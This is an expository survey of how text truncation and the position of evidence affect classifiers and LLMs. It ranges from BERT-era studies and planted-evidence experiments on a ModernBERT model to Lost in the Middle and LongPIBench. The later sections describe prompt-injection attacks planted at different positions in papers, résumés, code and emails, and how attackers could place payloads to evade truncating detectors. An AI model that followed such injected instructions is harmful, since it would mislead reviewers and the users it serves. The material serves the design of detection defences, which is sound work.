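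Keeping the end of a document sometimes works best. For *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, Lochstampfor and Roy (2026) used language models to write 3,201 conversations between a scammer and an elderly victim. Classifiers had to predict whether the victim complied, partly complied or refused. The conversations averaged 377 tokens, and the longest had 874. In validation runs, DistilBERT consistently did better with the last 512 tokens than with the first 512. Using the last 512, it scored 69.8% on the 324 test conversations, the same as Longformer, which read every conversation in full.

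That result makes sense, because a victim's final decision usually comes in the last few turns. The labels may exaggerate the effect, though, because Lochstampfor and Roy corrected about half of the original ones with software that gave weight to the final turns. They also published no test score for head-only truncation.

Medical posts on social media seem to have useful text at both ends. *SkIn* (Zhao and Che, 2022) compared BERT given the first 512 tokens with BERT given 128 tokens from each end. The shorter input gave higher accuracy on posts about symptoms (63.0% against 61.6%) and treatments (76.4% against 75.5%). The differences are 22 posts out of 1,557 and about 5 out of 631, so they don't establish that the shorter input is better, but half the tokens were evidently enough to match the accuracy of the longer input.

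### When the file format decides

Developers can also create the convention by how they assemble the input. *Evaluation design conditions the expert-vs-auto MeSH gap* (2026) describes a classifier for medical papers that took a title, an abstract and a list of subject terms as input, in that order. For papers on statins, 15.1% of inputs exceeded 512 tokens, and head-only truncation mostly removed subject terms. The experiment was meant to measure how much those terms helped. Putting them before the abstract would have preserved them but cut off the end of some abstracts.

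*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) studies classifiers that predict which of two chatbot conversations people preferred. The conversations in each pair can differ only in the final reply. With a limit of 384 tokens, head-only truncation made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and another 34 were identical before truncation. The classifier could not choose correctly between identical inputs. Its reported accuracy was 56.5% with these 649 pairs included and 61.5% without them.

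Truncation caused both problems, not the classifier. A developer could have found them before training by counting how often truncation removed the relevant part of the input.

### Newer encoders

Many recent comparisons still use old encoders. The job-advertisement and scam-conversation studies, from 2025 and 2026, tested truncation on BERT and DistilBERT. Work on newer models has mostly examined input length rather than which part of the input to keep. In *Semantic Preprocessing for LLM-based Malware Analysis*, for example, ModernBERT's higher limit of 1,024 tokens improved the classification of some malware families, especially droppers (programs that install other malware). Khan and T compared head-only, tail-only and head-plus-tail truncation on a ModernBERT model, but used documents with planted passages.

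It therefore remains unclear whether the old ranking of truncation methods holds for newer encoders on ordinary documents. Even with BERT, the best method depended on the collection. A longer limit would also make truncation unnecessary for many documents, since all of the scam conversations and most of the film reviews would fit into 1,024 tokens.

Longer inputs don't always improve classification. *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) trained classifiers to recognise uncertainty about economic policy in news articles. Longformer achieved an F1 score of 76.65 out of 100 when it read up to 2,048 tokens and the whole model was trained. Training only the final classification layer gave a score of 62.50. Classifiers trained this second way did best with 128 to 256 tokens and got worse with longer inputs. An existing detector may therefore need retraining to benefit from a higher token limit.

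Mutasodirin and Prasojo trained a separate classifier for each truncation rule and tested it on text cut the same way, so each score reflects both the rule and a classifier adapted to it. They didn't test changing the rule after training, as someone would do by downloading a detector trained on the beginnings of documents and switching it to tail-only truncation.

### Selecting text by its content

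*SkIn* selects text by score rather than by fixed position. A very small version of BERT scores eight 128-token segments of a post, then passes the highest-scoring segment and a little of the surrounding text to a full-sized BERT. This method reached 64.4% on the symptom posts and 79.5% on the treatment posts, ahead of both 512-token BERT and the version that read both ends of the post. The final classifier also received a summary vector of all eight segments, so the improvement did not come from the selection alone.

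A simpler method ranks sentences by how distinctive their words are. *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025) applied it to documents in Marathi, an Indian language. Accuracy was 79.84% with five selected sentences and 80.31% with the full text.

These methods can select useful text in an unusual position, but only if they recognise it as useful. *SkIn* learned to recognise such text from medical posts, and the Marathi system used word statistics. Neither study tested text written to avoid selection.

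### What changes when authors respond to the rule

All of these experiments draw their training and test documents from the same source, so they are a good way to choose a truncation rule for a stable stream of documents, such as articles from one news site or forms with a fixed layout. A developer can try each rule on a labelled sample and keep the one that performs best. The result should hold as long as the writers' habits don't change.

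He and colleagues came closest to testing whether writers' habits last, because they trained on older Stack Overflow posts and tested on newer ones. But Stack Overflow users had no reason to rearrange their questions in response to a tagging system. The measured accuracy doesn't predict how well a classifier will perform when authors do have a reason to rearrange their text, because the experiment didn't include such text.

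Tail-only truncation works on the scam conversations because they end soon after the victim decides. If the scammer kept chatting for another 512 tokens, truncation would remove the decision and leave only small talk. The 69.8% accuracy does not cover that case. Testing it would require moving the decisive passage while keeping the rest of the text the same.

### How short inputs hide failures on long ones

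A classifier can fail badly on long inputs and still have high average accuracy over a whole test set, even when no one is trying to evade it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs in a test set exceed the token budget. Two truncation rules give the same 96% accuracy on the short inputs, because neither rule cuts them. On the long inputs, one rule gives 90% accuracy and the other gives 50%, which is no better than chance with two labels.

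| Inputs | Number | Better rule | Worse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9,500 | 9,120 correct (96%) | 9,120 correct (96%) |
| Long | 500 | 450 correct (90%) | 250 correct (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,570 correct (95.7%) | 9,370 correct (93.7%) |

The overall scores differ by two points, so a developer could easily accept the worse rule as only slightly less accurate. With that rule, the detector would do no better than chance against an attacker who sends only long inputs.

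The IMDb results have the same problem on a smaller scale. If 12.69% of the test reviews were too long, truncation affected about 3,170 of them. If all 52 of head-only's extra errors came from those reviews, its error rate on them was 1.7 points higher than head-plus-tail's, compared with 0.21 points overall. The larger figure is no more certain, because both depend on the same 52 reviews.

A benchmark can contain almost no long documents. *ItColBERT* (2026) introduced an Italian search model that reads 512 tokens per document and tested it on four collections. In three of them, truncation affected between 0% and 1.4% of documents. In the fourth, it affected every document, and the model read only 20.2% of the collection's tokens. The keyword search baseline used the full text, so the original comparison on that collection was unfair to the neural models.

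Reporting accuracy by text length makes such failures visible. Marchitan and colleagues did this for their detector of machine-written text, which was 85% accurate overall on English. It performed worst on texts of roughly 500 to 1,500 tokens, which they attributed to the 512-token limit. The limit may be only part of the reason, because accuracy rose again for longer texts, which lose even more to truncation. The proportion of human-written texts could also have varied with length, which would affect accuracy because the detector was much worse at recognising human writing (68%).

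## Experiments with the decisive text planted at a known position

In ordinary documents, the effects of position and content are hard to separate, because writers put different things in different places. *Breaking the Token Barrier* (2023) separated them by inverting the order of European Union legal documents, whose key information normally comes first. Giving BERT extra sentences from the rest of the document improved on head-only truncation when the order was inverted, but made little difference when it was not.

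A more exact experiment places a short passage that decides the label at different positions in filler text, keeping the rest of the document as similar as possible. Khan and T did this with Laya, the multiple-choice model described earlier, and scored 93,275 requests.

### How Khan and T built the documents

Laya's 1,221 held-out test texts could not have revealed a truncation problem, because the longest had 312 tokens and the window holds 512. Khan and T therefore took 177 of these short texts as "evidence" and built long documents around them. The texts came from five tasks: judging sentiment, diagnosing a hardware failure, rating urgency, choosing among twelve topics, and a mixture of questions about departments and about customers likely to leave. Most evidence passages had 20 to 60 tokens. The filler consisted of irrelevant office notices about things like room bookings and badge rules.

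In the main experiment, each document had 1,800 tokens and the evidence started at one of ten offsets from 0 to 1,500. Khan and T ran every document with windows of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They tested three checkpoints, or saved versions of the model's weights:

- The released checkpoint is the public English version of Laya.
- The short-row checkpoint had further training on 2,818 texts with a median length of 34 tokens.
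- The long-row checkpoint had the same training plus 761 long examples, made by burying some of the short texts at random positions in 100 to 900 words of filler. It trained with a 1,024-token window.

A language model wrote the texts to match assigned labels, then labelled them without seeing the assignment. Khan and T dropped any text where the two labels differed. A second language model gave the same label to 94% to 99% of the remaining texts, depending on the task. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a model, not with human judges. This matters less when comparing positions, because the same evidence appears at each one.

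### Two separate losses

Laya lost accuracy when truncation removed the evidence, as expected, but it also lost accuracy on evidence that was still in the window.

| What the model received | Released | Short-row | Long-row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence with no filler | 79% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence first, then filler | 60.5% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Evidence after 100 tokens of filler | 38.4% | 34.5% | 74.0% |
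| Filler only, with the evidence cut off | 26.4% | 27.2% | 27.2% |

The two middle rows use the 2,048-token window, which holds the whole document. The top row comes from a separate experiment, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

When truncation removed the evidence, all three checkpoints scored about the same as uniform guessing among the options (27.0%) and below always choosing each question's most common label (35.6%). However, they favored a default answer rather than guessing at random, so their accuracy depended on how often that answer was right. On documents with no evidence, the released checkpoint gave the same answer to the sentiment question 90.7% of the time, and the short-row checkpoint gave the same answer every time.

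An attack detector would probably do worse than this. If truncation removes the payload, the remaining text is harmless and the detector should score it that way. The detection rate would then fall to the false-positive rate on the host text, which might be 1%, rather than to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Filler lowered the released checkpoint's accuracy by about 41 points, from 79% to 38.4%, even when the evidence was still inside the window. Cutting the evidence off lowered it by only another 12 points. The long-row checkpoint lost 20 points to filler and 47 to the cut. A model that classifies long documents well can therefore lose more accuracy to truncation, and the drop at the edge of the window is much easier to see. With a 512-token window, the long-row checkpoint scored 75.1% when the evidence started at token 400 and 27.7% when it started at token 500.

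### What filler does to visible evidence

Most of the accuracy loss came from filler placed before the evidence. When Khan and T kept the evidence 100 tokens from the start and lengthened the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens, accuracy did not fall. When they put the evidence at the end and lengthened the text before it, accuracy fell from 70% to 40% for the short-row checkpoint and from 83% to 59% for the long-row checkpoint. Truncation explains part of the final drop, because the 2,000-token documents slightly exceeded the space in the largest window for the hardware and topic questions, about 41% of the requests.

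Filler after the evidence could still lower the score. When the evidence started at token 400, the short-row checkpoint scored 55% with a 512-token window, where almost nothing followed the evidence. It scored 36% with a 768-token window, which let in another 256 tokens of filler.

The released checkpoint's score also depended on the kind of filler. With 800 tokens of filler, it scored 57% when the filler was encyclopedia sentences, 52% when it was office notices and 42% when it was texts from the other tasks, which look more like the model's normal inputs.

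Khan and T suggest, but did not test, that Laya bases its answer on the document as a whole, so a document that is mostly filler looks unremarkable. Another possible cause is ModernBERT's local attention, which spans 128 tokens and is used in 18 of the model's 28 layers, according to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of smaller versions of Laya. The answer options come just before the text, so evidence at the start is close to them, and 100 tokens of filler can push it out of local range. That would fit the steep drop in accuracy between the first two offsets and the fairly level accuracy afterward. *Avey-B* (2026), which introduced a rival encoder, suggests that the same attention pattern may lower ModernBERT's scores in tests with planted items. But the long-row checkpoint has the same architecture and kept most of its accuracy, so the attention pattern cannot be the whole explanation.

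Extra text can also hurt the classification of real documents. *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) classified scientific papers by the environmental impact of the species they discussed. BERT models given 15 selected sentences did better than ModernBERT given the full text. The selection method may explain part of this advantage, because the best selector directed attention to the right species, while the full-text models never received the species name.

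### The middle of a document that fits

Laya scored lowest with the evidence in the middle of a document, even when nothing was truncated. Khan and T placed the evidence in documents of about 600 tokens, which fit within the 1,024-token window. The released checkpoint scored 57.6% with the evidence at the start, 35.0% in the middle and 41.8% at the end. The short-row checkpoint scored 68%, 36% and 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the difference between middle and end is clear for the short-row checkpoint but could be noise for the released one.

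In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) also found that text in the middle was hardest to detect. They inserted an invented medical fact into French biomedical documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens and tested whether its presence could be detected from the encoder's classification vector. The encoders used the ModernBERT design and received no further training for the test. With standard training, accuracy fell from 57% on the shortest documents to 43% on the longest. Temporarily training the encoder to predict the next word, instead of filling in hidden words, raised overall accuracy from 51.6% to 62.2%, which is still low for a yes-or-no question. The gain was largest for facts in the middle.

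Researchers have found a similar dip in models that generate text, but those models process text differently from encoders. In both encoder studies, the size of the dip depended on training.

Position also affected which of two conflicting passages determined the label. When Khan and T joined two texts with opposite labels, the released checkpoint followed the earlier one in 32% of sentiment pairs and the later one in the rest. With 900 tokens of filler between the texts, the share following the earlier one rose to 71% when the model received the full document, and to 84% when a 512-token window cut off the later one.

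### Evidence cut in two

The earlier coverage calculations treated a partly visible payload as unseen. Khan and T placed the evidence across the edge of the 512-token window to measure how much a partial view helps the classifier.

| Share of the evidence in the window | Released | Short-row | Long-row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 20% | 29% | 31% | 34% |
| 40% | 38% | 39% | 48% |
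| 60% | 45% | 46% | 59% |
| 80% | 46% | 48% | 68% |
| 100% | 46% | 63% | 76% |

The long-row checkpoint's accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the share it could read. The released checkpoint gained nothing after 60%, perhaps because it used the evidence poorly anyway.

If a detector behaved like the long-row checkpoint, the strict coverage figures would be slightly too low. Counting partial views proportionally would raise the wrapped window's coverage in the 2,000-token example from 23.6% to 25.5%, which is the share of the document the detector reads. The correction would be larger for long payloads.

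Laya cuts text on the right, so this result comes from evidence that lost its last tokens. Removing the beginning of a passage could have a different effect.

### Confidence and the truncation flag

The model's confidence distinguished poorly, if at all, between requests with their evidence cut off and those with it in view. Khan and T tested this with AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen request with its evidence cut off gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen request with its evidence in view, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The released, short-row and long-row checkpoints scored 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55.

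The results behind these averages varied widely between questions. For the long-row checkpoint, AUROC was 0.77 on hardware failures but 0.24 on sentiment, where the model was usually *more* confident without the evidence. Confidence might therefore be useful for one fixed question, but a developer would have to measure it for that question and could find that confidence is higher when the evidence is missing.

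Confidence works much better for finding ordinary mistakes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of Laya and a commercial rival called Jev, found that confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. Accepting any answer above a threshold is riskier when the evidence has been cut off, though a developer who saw only results like these could reasonably adopt that rule. At a threshold of 0.9, Khan and T's long-row checkpoint accepted 69.0% of requests with visible evidence and got 18.2% of those wrong. With the evidence cut off, it accepted 59.3% and got 65.2% of those wrong.

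Laya's truncation flag is more reliable but less specific. It marks every shortened text, so it caught every request that had lost its evidence. But two-thirds of the flagged requests in the main experiment had kept all of their evidence. That proportion depends on how Khan and T built the documents, so it would be different in real traffic. They recommend rereading flagged texts with a larger window or a window scan instead of rejecting them. In adversarial text detection, the flag would at least identify inputs that the detector had not fully screened.

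### The rules compared on the same documents

Khan and T then compared ways of fitting a long document into the 512-token window. They placed each of 80 evidence texts at seven positions in documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens, which gave 1,120 documents per checkpoint.

Sentence selection kept the sentences that shared the most distinctive words with the question and the answer options. The window scan used windows of 312 tokens, moved in steps of 156. For multiple-choice questions, it took its answer from the window with the highest confidence. The windows overlapped enough for every evidence passage to fit inside at least one of them.

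| Method | Released | Short-row | Model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only | 28% | 33% | 1 |
| Tail-only | 32% | 33% | 1 |
| Head-plus-tail (25% + 75%) | 33% | 39% | 1 |
| Head-plus-tail (50% + 50%) | 34% | 39% | 1 |
| Sentence selection | 32% | 41% | 1 |
| Window scan | 40% | 46% | 6 or 11 |
| 1,024-token window | 30% | 36% | 1 |
| 2,048-token window | 33% | 39% | 1 |

Based on a count of positions, head-only and tail-only truncation should tie, and they did with the short-row checkpoint. The released checkpoint did 3.4 points better with tail-only, but the significance test (p = 0.021) overstated the certainty of this difference because it treated the 14 documents made from each evidence text as independent. Switching to tail-only would take little work because the code already has a setting for cutting on the left, off by default, as *Maya a1* (2026), another study of Laya, shows.

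Head-plus-tail did about five or six points better than head-only, although keeping two pieces gives slightly lower coverage under uniform placement. This is probably because the test positions included the very start and the very end, where a uniformly placed passage would rarely fall, and only head-plus-tail kept both.

The averages also don't show where each truncation rule failed. Head-only did well only when the evidence was at the very start, tail-only did well only when it was at the very end, and head-plus-tail did well at either end but not in the middle. The window scan was about equally accurate at every position.

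The scan and the 2,048-token window both read the entire document, so coverage cannot explain the scan's advantage. That advantage was 7.8 points for the released checkpoint, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 12.9, and 7.0 points for the short-row checkpoint. Khan and T attribute it to the scan's shorter windows, which surround the evidence with less filler. The scan's lead over the next-best method is less certain. With the short-row checkpoint, it beat sentence selection by 5.1 points, but the interval included zero. The released checkpoint reached only 40% with the scan, compared with 79% on the evidence alone.

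Scanning an 1,800-token document took 226 milliseconds, compared with 117 for a single pass over a text of similar length with the 2,048-token window. The scan needed 11 passes but took only about twice as long, partly because the software could process the windows together. These figures are rough because other jobs were using the same graphics processor.

Every document in this comparison contained evidence, so it did not measure the extra false alarms that a scan would cause in a detector.

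### Training on long documents

Khan and T did not run the long-row checkpoint in the comparison of rules because the graphics processor had no free memory. It is unknown whether a window scan would still beat a long window for a model that can use the long window, but the main experiment suggests that the long window would at least be competitive.

| Accuracy over all positions | 512-token window | 2,048-token window |
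|---|---|---|
| Released | 33.1% | 39.2% |
| Short-row | 36.4% | 39.8% |
| Long-row | 48.8% | 70.5% |

Raising the limit alone raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the released checkpoint and 3.4 points for the short-row checkpoint. The long-row checkpoint gained 21.6 points. It was 27.6 points more accurate than the short-row checkpoint when the evidence was visible, and 0.1 points more accurate when truncation had removed it.

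The improvement from long-row training depended on the filler. With the whole document in view, the training added 19.2 points when the filler was office notices, the type used in training, and 13.2 points when it was encyclopedia sentences, which were not used in training. It made no measurable difference when the filler was text from other tasks (−2.0 points, with an interval that included zero). A detector trained to find payloads in one kind of host text might likewise do no better in another kind, especially one that resembles the text it normally classifies.

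The gain also faded beyond the length used in training. With the 2,048-token window, the long-row checkpoint averaged 74% for evidence starting between tokens 100 and 800, but only 53% at tokens 1,000 and 1,500. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) links a similar limit to how a model encodes position. When models had to retrieve a six-digit number hidden in a collection of essays, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length for those with absolute position encoding, the kind the original BERT uses. ModernBERT uses rotary embeddings instead, so the long-row checkpoint's decline may have another cause.

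Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 27.6-point difference, even though Khan and T trained each checkpoint only once. Khan, R and P (2026) repeated the short-row training with different random seeds in *Altair-Nidhogg*. Two of the resulting models had similar overall accuracy, although they disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions. Differences of a few points, such as the one between the released and short-row checkpoints, could easily be noise. Khan and T also trained the long-row checkpoint on 27% more examples than the short-row one, and did not test whether extra short examples would have helped.

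Khan and colleagues put the retraining time for a model of this size at about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. When they combined the long examples with three other kinds of added training data, the model kept the benefits of all four on average.

### Whether other encoders behave the same way

The best evidence that position bias comes from training is a study of dense retrievers, search models that turn a query and each document into vectors and rank the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models as retrievers, including BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT. They trained four versions of each model: one on queries whose answers were always in the first third of the document, one on the middle third, one on the last third, and one on an even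 mixture of the three.

All eight models did better when the answer was in the same part of the document as in training. On one test of long passages, the large ModernBERT trained on early answers scored 0.778 out of 1 when the answer was at the beginning and 0.447 when it was at the end. The version trained on late answers scored 0.475 at the beginning and 0.743 at the end. Training with answers spread evenly through the documents reduced the relative gap between a model's best and worst positions by 56% to 87%, with little or no loss in average performance.

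This agrees with the Laya results, since the long-row checkpoint learned from evidence at random positions and became much less sensitive to position. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) also produced a position bias in BERT, by training it on questions whose answers were all at the same sentence position in their passages. A detector trained mostly on payloads at one end of the text could develop the same bias, and a test set built the same way would not reveal it. Yu and colleagues saw this in search, where models trained on early answers averaged 0.393 on three standard benchmarks and models trained on evenly spread answers averaged 0.345, because two of the benchmarks have most of their answers near the beginning.

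A higher input limit does not remove the bias by itself. M2-BERT, an encoder described in *Benchmarking and Building Long-Context Retrieval Models with LoCo and M2-BERT* (2024), accepts 32,768 tokens, but its score in a planted-passage test fell from 82.0 when the answer was in the first of 25 passages to 21.3 when it was in the last.

Yu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that position has little effect on rerankers, which read a query and a document together in one sequence. Laya also reads its question and text together, but it was highly sensitive to position. Training may explain the difference, because the short-row checkpoint learned almost entirely from very short texts. Position can also affect rerankers. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which rerankers learned a position bias from training data with early answers, and *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) found that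 even ranking models that accept long inputs had difficulty with documents whose relevant passage was far from the start.

### Neutral filler and an opponent's choice

Khan and T's preprint covers one English-language model design and uses artificial documents. The filler came from a small stock of sentences, and the filler next to the evidence was often cut off mid-sentence. Placing the evidence at sentence boundaries changed accuracy by only about two points, but natural documents also have headings, quotations and changes of topic, which could make the evidence easier or harder to find.

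None of the five tasks was attack detection. An injected instruction might stand out from a product page more clearly than a complaint stands out from office notices, so filler may affect detectors to a different degree. Measuring that effect requires testing detectors themselves on long inputs.

Khan and T also chose the positions in advance and averaged over them, while an attacker would look for the position where the model does worst. With the 512-token window, the long-row checkpoint averaged 48.8% but scored 28% at its worst position, no better than with no evidence. With the 2,048-token window, its worst result was 53%. The larger window raised the released checkpoint's worst result only from 27% to 33%, even though it let the model read every word.

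## Lost in the Middle: what it measured and whether it carries over to detection

Laya had the most trouble with evidence in the middle of a document, even when it could read the whole document. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar problem in several LLMs of the time, which answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of the input than when it was at the start or end. This seems to be a reason for developers to keep both ends when truncating text. If the protected model tends to overlook the middle, a payload there might do little harm, and the detector would lose little by skipping it.

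### The 2023 experiments

Liu, Lin and colleagues gave the models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were passages that a search system had ranked as highly relevant. The team moved the answer passage to different places in the list and measured how often the model's reply included a correct answer. The table shows the results with 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in total.

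| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 31.5% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo has the clearest U-shaped curve. It lost 22 points when the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, which put it slightly below its score with no passages, when it had to answer from memory. The other models fit the U shape less well. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across all positions. LongChat-13B lost 16 points and barely recovered when the answer was at the end. With only 10 passages, even GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only slightly higher with the answer at the end than in the middle (62.4% against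 61.2%).

The dip remained when the team replaced the relevant passages that lacked the answer with random Wikipedia passages, and when they shuffled the passages and told the model that the order was random. A longer context window didn't help. The version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that accepts 16,000 tokens scored within 0.3 points of the standard version at every position in the table.

A second experiment used random identifiers instead of ordinary language, so the models could not answer from memory. Each model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers and had to return the identifier paired with a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. With 300 pairs, about 15,000 tokens, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 45.6% at its worst position. Its score rose to 100%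 when the request appeared before the list as well as after it. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

### Models that read in both directions

All of these models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested two encoder-decoder models, which read the input in both directions before generating an answer. Flan-UL2's performance varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input fitted within the 2,048 tokens used in its training, but on longer inputs it dropped for middle positions. Flan-T5-XXL showed a similar trend. The researchers suggested that processing each passage together with later ones helps a model judge which passages matter.

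A fixed-length encoder also reads in both directions, and truncation usually keeps its input within the length it was trained on. The case in the 2023 study that is most like a detector is therefore the one with the smallest position effect. The match is loose, because Flan-UL2 generates answers and a detector outputs a score. Laya's dip also shows that reading in both directions does not always prevent the problem.

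### Longer inputs and newer models

On much longer inputs, models can do worst when a fact is at the start. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long inputs, placed the answer at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to about 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end and had difficulty when it was in the middle or earlier. On long inputs, they often did better with answers in the middle than at the start, though some models, including Llama-3, still tended to do better with answers near the beginning.

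*Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar bias towards the end of the input when models answered questions about code, especially in COBOL, an old business programming language. With 128,000 tokens of COBOL and the relevant passage at the start, only 40% of Llama-3.1-405B's generated answers were correct. If the positions where the protected model uses information best were a good guide to which text a detector should keep, these results would favour tail-only truncation over keeping both ends.

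The effect is also smaller in many newer models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage layout with different questions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 points for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original study. Each position had 500 questions, so chance could account for a gap of two or three points. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points, and larger gaps remained in some other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These 2026 results are for models answering without extended reasoning. The team describes models as nearly immune to position bias when reasoning is switched on.

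In other recent tests, the result depended heavily on the model. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly at every depth. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through the text. Claude-4.5-haiku's accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered toward the end.

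The effect of position also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found the usual dip in the middle when models had to supply a word or a paragraph, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. It attributes this to the models following superficial cues in the nearby text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work by Cuconasu and colleagues that found the bias marginal in practical search-and-answer systems, because position affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

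"Lost in the Middle" (2023) reports results for some models on some tasks, so a developer can't assume that an unfamiliar model uses information in the middle of its input less well. Measuring the size of the effect in that model requires testing it.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is positional attention bias, where a model gives more attention to certain positions regardless of the text there. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes a 2024 method for measuring this bias in decoders. The method moves the same dummy passage through every position in the input and records the attention weights at each one. Since the passage never changes, any difference in attention must come from position. The weights were U-shaped, like the accuracy curve, and the method uses them to correct the model's attention.

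Changing the attention directly gives stronger evidence. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) found the U-shaped curve in Qwen3 models of three sizes, then steered their attention toward passages 5 to 25. Accuracy in the middle rose enough to invert the curve. Steering attention toward every passage slightly worsened the dip. Extra attention to the middle is evidently enough to improve accuracy there, although other causes could still contribute.

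The bias may come from training. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, describes models trained on different kinds of recall task. Tasks that required information from far back in the input produced a bias toward the start, tasks weighted toward recent information produced a bias toward the end, and training on both produced the U-shaped curve.

Reading in a single direction strengthened decoders' preference for the start, and so did the attention sink, a tendency to put spare attention on the first few tokens when nothing in the text is relevant. Reading in both directions weakened the preference, in line with the Flan-UL2 result.

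Results in the 2023 study also varied with model size. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 performed better only when the relevant information was at the end of the input, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions performed better when it was at either end. Further training on instructions and human feedback reduced the 13-billion version's accuracy gap between the best and worst positions from 20 points to 10.

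Liu, Lin and colleagues also considered that a decoder processes the documents before the question, so it can't use the question to pick out what is relevant in them. That would explain why repeating the request fixed the search for random identifiers, though it can't explain the Wikipedia results. It may not apply to prompt injection, because a payload contains its own request and doesn't need a later question to make it relevant.

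### The argument for dropping the middle

The case for applying these results to a detector has three steps:

1. LLMs use information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the ends.
2. An LLM is therefore less likely to obey a payload in the middle.
3. A detector therefore loses little by not reading the middle.

The retests show that step 1 is true of some models but far from general. Step 2 has a different problem. The experiments behind step 1 gave models a question and had them find the answer among many passages that could plausibly contain it. No such question points a model to a payload, but an instruction in the middle of a résumé may stand out from the text around it. These differences could make position matter more or less.

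Skill at finding facts also poorly predicts other abilities. Yen and colleagues ranked 35 models on the standard version of the test, which hides one fact among unrelated essays, and compared that ranking with the models' rankings on realistic long-input tasks. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.8. Most models scored near 100% or near zero on the hidden-fact test, so it barely distinguished between them. Testing step 2 requires inserting an instruction and measuring whether the model follows it.

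### Attack success at the front, middle and end

Liu, Jia and colleagues ran such a test for LongPIBench, published in August 2026. An LLM had to review a scientific paper, screen a résumé against a job description, review a code change, or summarise an email thread and draft a reply. For each task, the team used GPT-5 to generate 100 documents in stages, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. They also tested attacks on real papers, résumés, code reviews and emails, but the position results come from the synthetic documents.

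An attack succeeded if the model rated the paper 8 or 9 out of 9, declared the candidate qualified, approved the code change, or included the attacker's link in the email summary. The table gives the success rate for each placement, with the exact location in brackets. The last column shows how often the model produced the same outcome with no payload in the document.

| Task | Front | Middle | End | No attack |
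|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 92% (introduction) | 100% (methodology) | 100% (conclusion) | 3% |
| Résumé screening | 100% (education) | 100% (work experience) | 100% (footnote) | 7% |
| Email summary | 62% (first sentence) | 71% (middle of attachment) | 70% (last sentence) | 0% |
| Code review | 53% (first line) | 85% (middle of code) | 87% (last line) | 13% |

Payloads in the middle were never less effective than those at the front, and they were within two points of those at the end in every task. The first result is the opposite of what step 2 predicts, and the second shows no sign of the difference it predicts between the middle and the end. If these figures held generally, a head-plus-tail detector would use part of its budget on the front, where payloads are least effective, and skip the middle, where they work about as well as anywhere.

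Code review provides the strongest evidence that position matters. Its success rates at the front and in the middle differ by 32 points, which is about five standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. This is also much larger than the effect of changing the document template, which moved the success rate in this task by up to 12 points. In paper review, eight of the 100 attacks at the front failed and none of those in the middle did, which is unlikely to be chance. The nine-point difference in the email task could easily be noise. Résumé screening gives no information about position, because every attack succeeded.

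Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that the later a payload appears in the document, the less likely the model is to follow the earlier, legitimate instructions instead. That would explain the weak results for payloads at the front. It would also mean the effect depends on where an application puts its own instructions, so repeating them after the document might change the pattern.

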